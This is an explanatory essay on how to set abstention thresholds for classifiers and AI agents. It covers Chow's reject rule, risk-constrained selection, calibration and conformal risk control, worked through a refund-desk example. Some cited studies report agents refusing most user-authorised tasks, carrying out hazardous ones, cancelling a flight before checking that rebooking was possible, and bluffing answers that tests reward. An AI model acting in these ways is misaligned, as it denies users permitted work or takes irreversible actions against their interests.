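# Chow's reject rule and target error rates: two ways to set an abstention threshold

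## What has to be decided when a system may act or defer?

A reject option lets an automated system withhold its output on cases where it would probably be wrong. An ordinary machine-learning model returns a prediction for every input, however doubtful. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a model should not do this where mistakes can have severe consequences. The idea of a reject option goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. To abstain is to withhold an answer or an action, as a translation program does when it leaves a doubtful word in the original language. To defer is to abstain and pass the case to a person or another system, as a bank's fraud filter does when it sends an odd payment to an analyst.

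*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain, novelty and ambiguity. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data, while an ambiguous one may look familiar but still be hard to classify. Thresholds on the probability of error address ambiguity but can fail on novel inputs, because the model may estimate a low probability of error for them.

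Someone has to decide how uncertain a system must be before it defers. Chow's cost-based rule computes the threshold from the stated costs of an error and a deferral. The risk-constrained rule starts from the highest error rate the designer will tolerate among the cases the system handles itself, then uses data to set the threshold so that the system handles as many cases as that limit permits. The second rule exists largely because people often don't have the numbers the first requires. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes applications where the two costs come in different units. For example, the cost of a missed tumour might be measured in years of life and the cost of a deferral in minutes of a radiologist's time.

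### Risk, cutoff and coverage

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents (language models that can use software tools) on hospital audit questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent returns a verdict with a stated confidence. The hospital needs a policy for which verdicts to accept as they stand and which to defer to a clinician.

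The conditional risk of a case x, written r(x), is the probability that the system is wrong if it acts on x. If the agent gets 8 in 100 audits of exactly this kind wrong, r(x) is 0.08. The cutoff is the conditional risk above which the system defers. With a cutoff of 0.10, the hospital accepts a verdict with a risk of 0.08 but sends one with a risk of 0.15 to a clinician. Many systems report confidence instead of risk. The confidence threshold is one minus the cutoff, so the same policy accepts verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 or more.

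Two further quantities describe the policy as a whole. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts. If the hospital accepts 700 of 1,000 verdicts, coverage is 70 percent. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases, so if 35 of those 700 verdicts are wrong, selective risk is 5 percent. (Where errors differ in size, selective risk can be defined as the average loss instead.) Lowering the cutoff reduces coverage and normally reduces selective risk too, because the most doubtful cases drop out first. Selective risk is easily confused with the cutoff, which applies to each accepted case individually rather than to their average. A cutoff of 0.10 can therefore go with an error rate of 5 percent.

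These decisions require calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match observed frequencies. If 1,000 verdicts each carry a reported risk of 0.10, about 100 should turn out wrong. If 250 do, the hospital's cutoff of 0.10 lets through cases it was meant to stop. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a small model built for such decisions, adds that calibration must hold for the population the system is used on. "Calibration" can also mean choosing a threshold on held-out data, which are cases not used in training. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this sense when it calls the choice of a threshold under a risk limit "the central calibration problem".

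Calibrated probabilities can still be useless. An agent that is right on 80 percent of cases and reports a risk of 0.20 for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, and it gives a cutoff nothing to work with. The estimates must also separate the good verdicts from the bad. In the hospital audits, Chatrath and colleagues found two models with practically the same accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 72.8 percent and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at 72.5 percent. They then asked how much human review each would need before agent and clinicians together got 76 percent of all audits right. The answer was 39.2 percent of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence did more to pick out its own mistakes. (The 76 percent counts the reviewed cases as well, so it is not one minus a selective risk.)

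A threshold is a rule outside the model that the operator applies to a finished answer and can change at any time. *GLiDE* distinguishes this from explicit abstention, where the model can answer "I don't know" and training determines when it does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does something like explicit abstention when it stops to ask its user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An operator can combine the two mechanisms by accepting the model's "I don't know" and deferring any other answer that doesn't meet the threshold.

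### What errors and deferrals cost

The error cost, L, is the loss from one wrong action. If a shop pays a 100-dollar refund that it did not owe, L is 100 dollars. The deferral cost, D, is the loss from one deferral, in the same unit. If a clerk spends 5 dollars' worth of time on a deferred request, D is 5 dollars.

Designers tend to think about L and forget D. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 11,069 customer-service chats that an AI agent handled under human supervision on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The agent finished 35 percent of them without escalating to its supervisor. When monitoring software detected a question beyond the agent's abilities and called in the supervisor, the chat took 19.1 percent longer than a comparable chat that a person had handled from the start, with no measurable loss of quality.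 When the software called for help only after the customer had become frustrated, the chat took 40.8 percent longer and the customer's rating was 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale. The study matched chats by their recorded traits, but escalated chats may have been harder in unrecorded ways, so some of the extra time may be due to the question rather than the handover. Even so, D plainly includes more than a clerk's wage, and it grows when the deferral comes late.

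A cutoff that is too low therefore makes an agent useless, because it hands back nearly everything and its owner repeatedly incurs D for work the agent could have done. A cutoff that is too high makes the agent harmful, because it acts on cases it should have left alone. Both failures occur in practice. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven language models on simulated personnel and server-administration tasks. A careful agent would have stopped in 120 of the tasks, and the user had authorised the action in 24. With no instructions about stopping, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, completed 91.7 percent of the authorised tasks but blocked only 50.8 percent of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 61.7 percent of the hazardous tasks but completed only 29.2 percent (7 of 24) of the authorised ones.

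The percentages are rough because they come from twenty-four tasks, and neither model used a numerical cutoff. Still, Opus turned down most of what the user had permitted and also missed more than a third of the hazards. Moving a cutoff would not fix both problems, because it reduces one kind of failure by increasing the other. How much one rises as the other falls depends on the risk estimates.

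### The refund agent

Refund approval is one of the tasks that OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests for agents, and it is a convenient example because the costs of errors and deferrals can both be measured in money. Suppose that a shop's agent can either settle each refund request itself or pass it to a clerk. The agent knows the conditional risk of each request, and these risks are spread uniformly between 0 and 0.20, with an average of 0.10. Every error costs 100 dollars. A deferral costs 5 dollars, including the cost of any mistakes the clerk makes.

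The numbers are invented, but 5 dollars is a realistic order of magnitude. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median cost of 13.50 dollars per customer contact by phone, chat or email and 1.84 dollars per self-service contact.

Always acting and always deferring are policies that need no threshold. If the agent always acts, it errs on one request in ten, and at 100 dollars an error the expected cost is 0.10 × 100 = 10 dollars a request. If it always defers, the cost is 5 dollars a request. Over 1,000 requests, the shop loses about 10,000 dollars by always acting, through some 100 errors, and 5,000 dollars by always deferring.

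So the shop would do better to switch the agent off than to let it settle everything, even though the agent is right nine times in ten. With other costs the order could reverse, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the two policies. Some tests of agents deliberately leave this comparison out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and abstain on the other, and gives credit only for getting both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero (the best of 17 models reached 59.5 percent). This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can tell cases apart, but it cannot help the shop choose between the two policies, because it gives both the same score when one costs twice as much as the other.

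Both policies also ignore what the agent knows about each request's risk. Some requests carry almost no risk and others a risk of one in five, so a single rule for all of them misses whatever the shop could save by treating them differently.

### Labels and actions

Chow's problem concerned labels, which have no effect until somebody acts on them. An agent's output may be a tool call, a command that another program carries out. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, simulates a refund desk where the agent can write to the customer, escalate the request or issue a refund. The agent's messages do not change the shop's records. A refund goes through if the order exists, the amount is positive and within the order's total, and the order has not already been refunded. The tool does not check whether the customer is entitled to the money, so the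 agent must judge that, and a refund that meets the other conditions is paid even if the agent is wrong.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the two kinds of failure informational and operational. A user can notice an informational failure, such as a wrong answer, and discard it. The effects of an operational failure, such as deleting a record or completing a payment by mistake, persist after the conversation ends. The order of steps therefore matters. Liu and colleagues told agents to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, when deferring could no longer prevent the traveller from losing the flight. It makes no difference whether a classifier applies its threshold before or after producing a label, but an agent has to check before it makes an irreversible call.

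Agents also work in sequences, and an unverified assumption at one step carries over into the next. If each of ten steps has a 2 percent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 18 percent. A cutoff of 10 percent on each step would never trigger, even though the chance of error over the whole task is well above that. Whoever sets a threshold for an agent must therefore decide whether a case is a single call or the whole task up to the first action that can't be undone.

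The third difference is that the cost of an error varies. Order totals in the *trajectory-judge* refund desk run from 24 to 480 euros, so one wrong full refund can cost twenty times as much as another, and the flat 100 dollars of the running example is a simplification. The spread is wider across agents in general. Anthropic used its own model to rate a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. It rated 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, as irreversible, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the shares may be different at a refund desk.

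OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to have a person oversee high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until the agent has proved reliable. OpenAI thus ranks errors by severity, but gives no figure for that severity or for the reliability required.

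## What threshold follows from stated costs?

Once a designer has stated L and D, finding the threshold takes one line of algebra. An agent that acts on case x is wrong with probability r(x), and a wrong action costs L, so acting costs r(x) × L on average. Deferring costs D however risky the case is. Deferring is therefore cheaper when r(x) × L > D, which is the same as

r(x) > D/L.

This is Chow's rule, with cutoff D/L. When r(x) equals D/L, the two options have the same expected cost. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both does not change it.

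For the refund agent, D/L is 5/100, or 0.05, so the agent should settle requests with a risk of up to 5 percent and pass the rest to the clerk. Because the risks range uniformly from 0 to 0.20, the agent settles a quarter of the requests (25 percent coverage), and their average risk is 0.025 (2.5 percent selective risk). Per request, errors cost the shop an average of 0.25 × 0.025 × 100 = 0.625 dollars and deferrals cost 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 dollars, for a total of 4.375 dollars. Over 1,000 requests that is 4,375 dollars, against 5,000 for always deferring and 10,000 for always acting.

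| Cutoff | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per request (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always defer) | 0% | – | 5.00 |
| 0.025 | 12.5% | 1.25% | 4.53 |
| 0.05 (Chow's rule) | 25% | 2.5% | 4.38 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 5% | 5.00 |
| 0.15 | 75% | 7.5% | 6.88 |
| 0.20 (always act) | 100% | 10% | 10.00 |

Small mistakes in estimating the costs lose little money. A shop that estimated the cost of a deferral at 4 or 6 dollars instead of 5 would choose a cutoff of 0.04 or 0.06 and lose two and a half cents per request. Large mistakes can lose much more. At a cutoff of 0.10, the agent settles half of all requests but saves the shop nothing.

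The cutoff also doesn't depend on how many hard cases arrive. If the risks ran up to 0.40 instead of 0.20, the agent should still defer cases with risk above 0.05, although coverage would fall to 12.5 percent.

### Chow's two papers

Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could reject those. Chow (1957) treated each reading as a statistical decision, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The weights could differ from one error to another. Chow remarks in the paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow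 with the general solution and describes the special case derived above, in which all errors have the same loss, all rejections have the same smaller loss and correct readings have none.

For designers who treat all errors alike, Chow also offered the criterion of minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. According to Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, the 1957 paper solved both versions of the problem, and both solutions are cutoffs on the conditional risk. To see why, suppose the refund agent settles a request with a risk of 0.08 and defers one with a risk of 0.03. Swapping the two leaves the clerk's workload unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.05. When no such swap is left, every accepted request is at least as safe as every deferred one, so the policy is a cutoff. No policy with the same coverage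 therefore has a lower selective risk than a cutoff, and the costs only determine which cutoff to use.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a general relation by which the error rate can be calculated directly from the reject function, which gives the share of cases deferred at each cutoff. For example, with 1,000 refund requests, raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01 moves 50 requests from the clerk to the agent at each step. The first 50 have an average risk of 0.005 and add 0.25 expected errors, the next 50 have an average risk of 0.015 and add 0.75, and the remaining steps add 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25. The sum is 6.25 errors, which is 2.5 percent of the 250 accepted requests, as before.

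With infinitely small steps the sum becomes an integral. If R(t) is the share of cases deferred at cutoff t, the share of all cases that the agent accepts and gets wrong is

E(t) = −∫₀ᵗ s dR(s).

At the refund desk, R(t) = 1 − 5t, so E(0.05) is the integral of 5s from 0 to 0.05, which is 0.00625. Dividing by the coverage of 0.25 gives 0.025 again.

The relation lets a shop predict the agent's errors by counting deferrals, without checking which decisions were right. The shop can then audit a sample and compare. If the audit finds many more errors than predicted, the agent's risk estimates are too low.

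Shekhar and colleagues point out that most later research has kept Chow's fixed cost for each deferral and assumed that the designer knows it. The designer still has to estimate r(x) from data. In 2006, Herbei and Wegkamp worked out how fast the extra cost of a learned classifier, compared with the ideal rule, shrinks as the training data grow. One of the methods they analysed estimates the probabilities and then applies Chow's rule as if the estimates were exact.

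### The value of acting and the reviewer's mistakes

So far a correct action has been worth nothing in itself. Suppose that an instant, correct decision on a refund earns the shop goodwill worth V. Acting then brings in V × (1 − r(x)) and loses r(x) × L, while deferring loses D. Setting the two equal gives a cutoff of

(V + D)/(V + L).

With V at 5 dollars, the cutoff nearly doubles to 10/105, or about 0.095, because a deferral now costs the shop 5 dollars in goodwill as well as 5 dollars for the clerk.

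This formula assumes that deferring forfeits V. If a correct answer from the clerk pleases the customer just as much, deferring is worth V − D and the cutoff becomes D/(V + L), or about 0.048. This is slightly below the original 0.05 because an error by the agent now also loses the goodwill. The same 5 dollars can therefore raise or lower the cutoff, so the designer has to find out how much of the value survives a handover.

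The clerk can also be wrong. If a reviewer errs with probability h, and the reviewer's errors cost as much as the agent's, a deferral costs D + h × L. The agent should then defer when

r(x) > D/L + h.

Here D covers only the handover and the reviewer's time. The 5 dollars in the running example also included the clerk's mistakes, so D might be 3 dollars, with the other 2 coming from a 2 percent chance of a 100-dollar error. The cutoff is then 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, as before. If overworked clerks start to get 6 percent of their cases wrong, the cutoff rises to 0.09 and the agent should settle more requests itself.

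An average value of h can mislead, because a request that is hard for the agent is often hard for the clerk too. Deferring a request is worthwhile only if the agent's risk on that request exceeds the clerk's by more than D/L. Suppose the agent's risk is 0.15 and the clerk's is 0.13. Deferring would avoid 2 dollars of expected loss but cost 3 dollars of the clerk's time, so the agent should keep the request, even though its risk is three times the usual cutoff.

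### When deferral can pay at all

A system that picks the most probable of K labels is right with probability at least 1/K, so its conditional risk never exceeds 1 − 1/K. If D/L is at or above that figure, the system never defers. For it to defer at all, a deferral must cost less than half as much as an error with two labels, and less than nine-tenths as much with the ten digits.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) follows most of the literature in assuming that D/L is below 0.5, however many labels there are. Under this assumption, the system abstains whenever it is more likely wrong than right, which suits applications that aim to avoid harmful errors. The assumption does not have to hold. If deferring a digit cost 0.7 times as much as an error, the reader should accept a digit with an estimated 40 percent probability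 of being right.

Deferral can meet the condition and still not be worth its cost. The refund agent chooses between two answers, so the general bound on the cost of a deferral is 50 dollars. But the agent's riskiest requests have a risk of only 0.20, so it should settle every request itself once a deferral costs 20 dollars.

### Unequal errors need two cutoffs

Suppose a shop loses 100 dollars when its agent pays a refund it does not owe, and 250 when the agent refuses one it does owe, because the customer leaves for good. Let p be the probability that the customer is entitled to the money. Paying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, refusing costs p × 250, and deferring to a clerk costs 5. The agent should pay when p is above 0.95, refuse when p is below 0.02, and defer in between. A single confidence threshold of 0.95 for both decisions would be too lenient on refusals. At p = 0.04, for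 instance, the agent would refuse with 0.96 confidence, at an expected cost of 10 dollars, twice the cost of asking the clerk.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found the two thresholds for classifiers whose scores are not true probabilities. The method uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as its score threshold varies. The costs and class frequencies determine the slopes of two straight lines, and the points where these lines touch the upper edge of the curve give the two thresholds. If the slopes come in the wrong order, no interval is left between the thresholds, and rejecting cases does not lower the expected cost. Santos-Pereira and Pires later linked this method to a generalisation of Chow's rule in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005).

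Tortorella tried the method on the medical records of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes, under seven sets of costs. Rejection was worthwhile in only three of them, and comparing two neighbouring sets shows why. In one, a correct diagnosis was worth 50 for a diabetic patient and 25 for a healthy one, a missed case of diabetes cost 50, a false alarm cost 25 and a rejection cost 12.5. Under these costs, the most doubtful patient has a one-in-three probability of diabetes. Either label has an expected value of zero for her, which is better than the −12.5 of a rejection. The next set doubled the costs of both errors and kept the other values the same. Either label then had an expected value of about −16.7 for the same patient, so rejection became the better choice.

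Under the highest error losses, 400 and 200, the classifier rejected 70 percent of the diabetic patients and 57 percent of the healthy ones, and the average utility rose from −40.0 to −26.1. The test set was only part of the roughly 154 records held back from training, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the experiment is a useful warning against adding a reject option only because errors "could be serious", since whether it helps also depends on the benefits of correct decisions.

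### Penalties in the grading of language models

Anyone who may leave an exam question blank faces the same problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models bluff partly because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". V is then 1 and both D and L are 0, so the cutoff (V + D)/(V + L) is 1 and a model gets its best score by answering everything. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

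They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The formula with V gives the same result, because L = t/(1 − t) makes the cutoff 1 − t.

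A target of 0.5 therefore requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 a penalty of 3 and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The version of the paper dated 4 September 2025 prints 2 for the target of 0.75. This must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of 0.67. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as precedents for such penalties. A quarter-point penalty corresponds to a target of 0.2, the chance of guessing right among five options.

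At the refund desk, a correct decision by the agent saves the shop 5 dollars compared with deferring, and a wrong one loses it 95 dollars. The ratio of loss to saving is 19. Here also, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold t so that t/(1 − t) equals this ratio, which gives t = 0.95.

Chow derives the threshold from the harm, whereas Kalai and colleagues choose a threshold first and set the penalty to match. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For a test, they accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. That seems reasonable, since the test is meant to show whether a model can adjust to whatever threshold the instructions state (they leave open whether existing models do). But a good score at t = 0.9 does not show that 0.9 is the right threshold for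 a shop's refunds.

The threshold t is the lowest confidence at which the model answers, not a target for its error rate on the questions it answers (the selective risk). If t is 0.75 and a well-calibrated model's confidence on those questions is spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, the model gets 12.5 percent of them wrong.

### What happens when the probabilities are wrong

A shop that knows its costs exactly can still lose money if the agent misestimates the risk it compares with D/L. Suppose that the refund agent is overconfident and reports half the true risk. A request with a true risk of 0.10 then has a reported risk of 0.05, so the agent settles every request with a true risk up to 0.10. As the table above shows, coverage is then 50 percent and the cost is 5 dollars a request, the same as if the clerk handled every request. Based on the reported risks, the shop would expect 12.5 errors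 in 1,000 requests, but it would get 25.

An agent that reported a third of the true risk would cost 6.88 dollars a request, which is more than using no agent. Underconfidence is cheaper in this example. An agent that reported twice the true risk would settle only requests with a true risk of up to 0.025 and would cost 4.53 dollars a request.

A designer can't assume that a language model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. They matched less closely afterward, and that later version is the one users get. Newer models may differ.

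If the agent always reports half the true risk, the requests are still in the right order, and a cutoff of 0.025 on the reported risk restores the intended policy. But the shop needs a sample of checked decisions to find that factor.

Estimation errors that differ from class to class are harder to correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate reject threshold for each class and report that this did better than Chow's rule in classifying remote-sensing images.

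In a variant of the refund example, the agent proposes to pay half of the requests and refuse the other half. True risks run from 0 to 0.20 in both groups, and every error again costs 100 dollars. The agent estimates the risk correctly for refusals but reports half the true risk for payments. With a single cutoff of 0.05, the average cost is 4.69 dollars a request. The best single cutoff on the reported scale is 0.03, which is a little too strict for refusals and a little too lenient for payments but lowers the cost to 4.44 dollars. Separate cutoffs of 0.05 for refusals and 0.025 for payments bring it back to 4.38 dollars. Separate cutoffs therefore save only six cents a request over the best single cutoff, and the shop needs enough checked decisions of each kind to set them, so they are most useful when the distortions are large and labelled data are plentiful.

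Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead avoid estimating the probabilities, which they consider difficult with deep neural networks. Chow's rule depends only on which side of the cutoff a case lies. If D/L is 0.2, the system should accept a positive label whenever its probability is above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. For two labels, they therefore train one classifier to predict "positive" only above 0.8 and another to predict "positive" above 0.2. The system accepts a label when both classifiers agree and abstains when they don't. The drawback is that the shop has to retrain the classifiers whenever D/L changes, for example when the clerks' wages rise. With calibrated probabilities, it would only have to change the cutoff.

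## What threshold follows from a target error rate?

A shop that cannot put a price on a wrong refund may still know how many it will tolerate. Suppose it decides that at most 5 percent of the decisions the agent makes by itself may be wrong. That figure is the target risk, and the shop wants the agent to settle as many requests as it can within it:

maximise coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ target risk.

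Franc and colleagues credit this formulation to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek and prove that its solution, like Chow's, is a cutoff on the conditional risk. For the refund agent, whose selective risk is always half the cutoff, a target of 5 percent gives a cutoff of 0.10 and 50 percent coverage. With a target of 10 percent or more, the agent can settle everything.

The calculation requires the agent's true error rate at each cutoff, not L or D. The shop can only estimate that rate from a calibration set, a sample of past requests on which somebody has checked the agent's decisions. Choosing the most lenient cutoff whose error rate in the sample is 5 percent or less is too optimistic. If the true error rate at some cutoff is 6 percent, a sample of 200 accepted requests will have an error rate of 5 percent or less about one time in three, and a search over many cutoffs favours those whose sample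 error rates are low by chance.

### A margin for luck

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. The designer chooses a target risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. If the system got k of m accepted cases wrong, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

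where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer when the true error rate is b. If the refund agent gets 6 of 250 accepted requests wrong, its observed error rate is 2.4 percent, but with δ at 0.05 the upper bound is 4.7 percent.

The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and first tries accepting the more confident half. If the bound on their error rate is below the target, it tries a more lenient threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. A set of 1,000 cases takes ten steps. Each step is another chance for the bound to fall below the true error rate, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps. With δ at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the bound for 6 errors in 250 rises from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

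Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ at 0.001 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to test it. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the classifier answered on 78.6 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those answers wrong. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, one classifier met a 2 percent target while answering on 59 percent of the images, with an answer counted as correct if any of the classifier's five best guesses was right.

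The confidence score only has to rank the cases usefully, so the overconfident agent that reports half of every true risk would do no harm here. A bad ranking lowers coverage, by an amount that depends on the score, but doesn't break the guarantee. When two scores were each set to 60 percent coverage on ImageNet, the classifier's single best guess was wrong 10 percent of the time with one and more than 20 percent with the other.

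### Testing each threshold as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its true selective risk is above the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the target. At a cutoff of 0.05, the refund agent's 6 errors in 250 have a p-value of 0.031 against a target of 5 percent. A threshold passes when its p-value is at or below the test's level. If that level is δ, this is the same as requiring an upper bound on the selective risk no higher than the target.

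The simplest way to allow for many candidate thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by their number. With twenty thresholds and a δ of 0.05, each would need a p-value of at most 0.0025. *Learn then Test* recommends fixed-sequence testing when the designer has a good idea which thresholds are safest. The designer fixes the order before looking at the results, usually from strict to lenient, then tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

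The table shows a plausible calibration set of 1,000 refund requests, with error counts close to what the agent's true risks would produce.

| Cutoff | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.03 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.04 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
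| 0.06 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.10 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 6.9% |

If the shop tests cutoffs in order starting at 0.02, those up to 0.05 pass and testing stops at 0.06. This gives the shop 25 percent coverage, half of what it could get if it knew the true risks. With 10,000 checked requests and errors in the same proportions, cutoffs up to 0.08 would pass and coverage would be 40 percent. With a Bonferroni correction for twenty cutoffs, no cutoff in the table would pass, since the lowest p-value is 0.018.

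The starting point also matters, because a sequence that began at 0.01 would stop at once. Fifty requests are too few to show an error rate below 5 percent, even if the agent gets all of them right. In their ImageNet test, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

The same method can enforce several limits together. The shop could set a separate limit on wrong refusals, as Neyman–Pearson classification does for one kind of error, and certify only thresholds that pass the test for every limit.

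### A guarantee that holds on average

Both methods guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the threshold chosen from the calibration set keeps selective risk within the target. If 100 shops each calibrated an agent with δ at 0.05, we would expect about five at most to get a threshold that is too lenient. The guarantee doesn't limit how far the selective risk in those shops could exceed the target.

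Conformal risk control offers a weaker promise that costs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the setting

λ̂ = inf{ λ : (n/(n + 1)) × R̂ₙ(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α }.

Here λ is the setting to be chosen, such as a confidence threshold, and larger values are more cautious. R̂ₙ(λ) is the average loss at that setting over the n calibration cases, α is the target, and B is the largest loss that one case can cause, which must be finite. "Inf" gives the least cautious setting that satisfies the inequality.

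In effect, the rule adds one case with the worst possible loss to the calibration set, to stand for the new case whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the shop counts a loss of 1 when the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, including when it defers. If errors may affect at most 2.5 percent of all requests and the shop has checked 999, the rule allows 24 errors, since (24 + 1)/1,000 is 0.025. The resulting cutoff is about 0.098, which gives 49 percent coverage, close to the 50 percent that the true risks would allow.

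The limit here is on errors as a share of all requests, not just the accepted ones, so an agent that acted on only 25 of 1,000 requests and got every one wrong would also meet it.

The expected loss on a new case is at most α, but this expectation is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A particular shop with a particular calibration set may be above the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10 percent on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results were roughly bell-shaped, a little under half of the splits exceeded the limit. (Some of the spread comes from the test sets, which had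 only 781 images each.)

A company that calibrates hundreds of agents and cares about their combined error rate may be content with the average guarantee, but a hospital that sets one threshold and uses it for a year probably wants the stronger one. A method's name is not enough to tell which guarantee it gives. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, for example, uses "conformal risk control" for a method with a 1 − δ guarantee, based on the same binomial bound Geifman and El-Yaniv used.

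### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

Conformal risk control assumes that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which claims to improve on any valid procedure of this kind, keeps the same condition. The number of wrong actions satisfies it, because deferring another case never adds an error. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted requests, can violate it. If an agent gets 1 of 10 accepted requests wrong and a stricter threshold removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 10 to 11.1 percent.

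The rise in that example could be due to chance in a small sample, but the true selective risk can also rise if the confidence score is poor. Suppose the agent accepts 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong. Twenty of those errors involve forged receipts so convincing that they are among the 200 requests the agent is most confident about. Accepting only those 200 requests would double the error rate from 5 to 10 percent. This would not happen if the score ranked requests by their true risk.

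Without the condition, the rule may pick a threshold that passes only by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work through an extreme case. The target is 5 percent, and there are 99 calibration cases. The first 100 thresholds each have a true error rate of 10 percent, and one last threshold has an error rate of zero. Each bad threshold has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, which here means making 4 errors or fewer on the calibration cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 92 percent, and the expected error rate is 9.2 percent. The danger is smaller in practice because real thresholds share most of their accepted cases, so their errors are far from independent.

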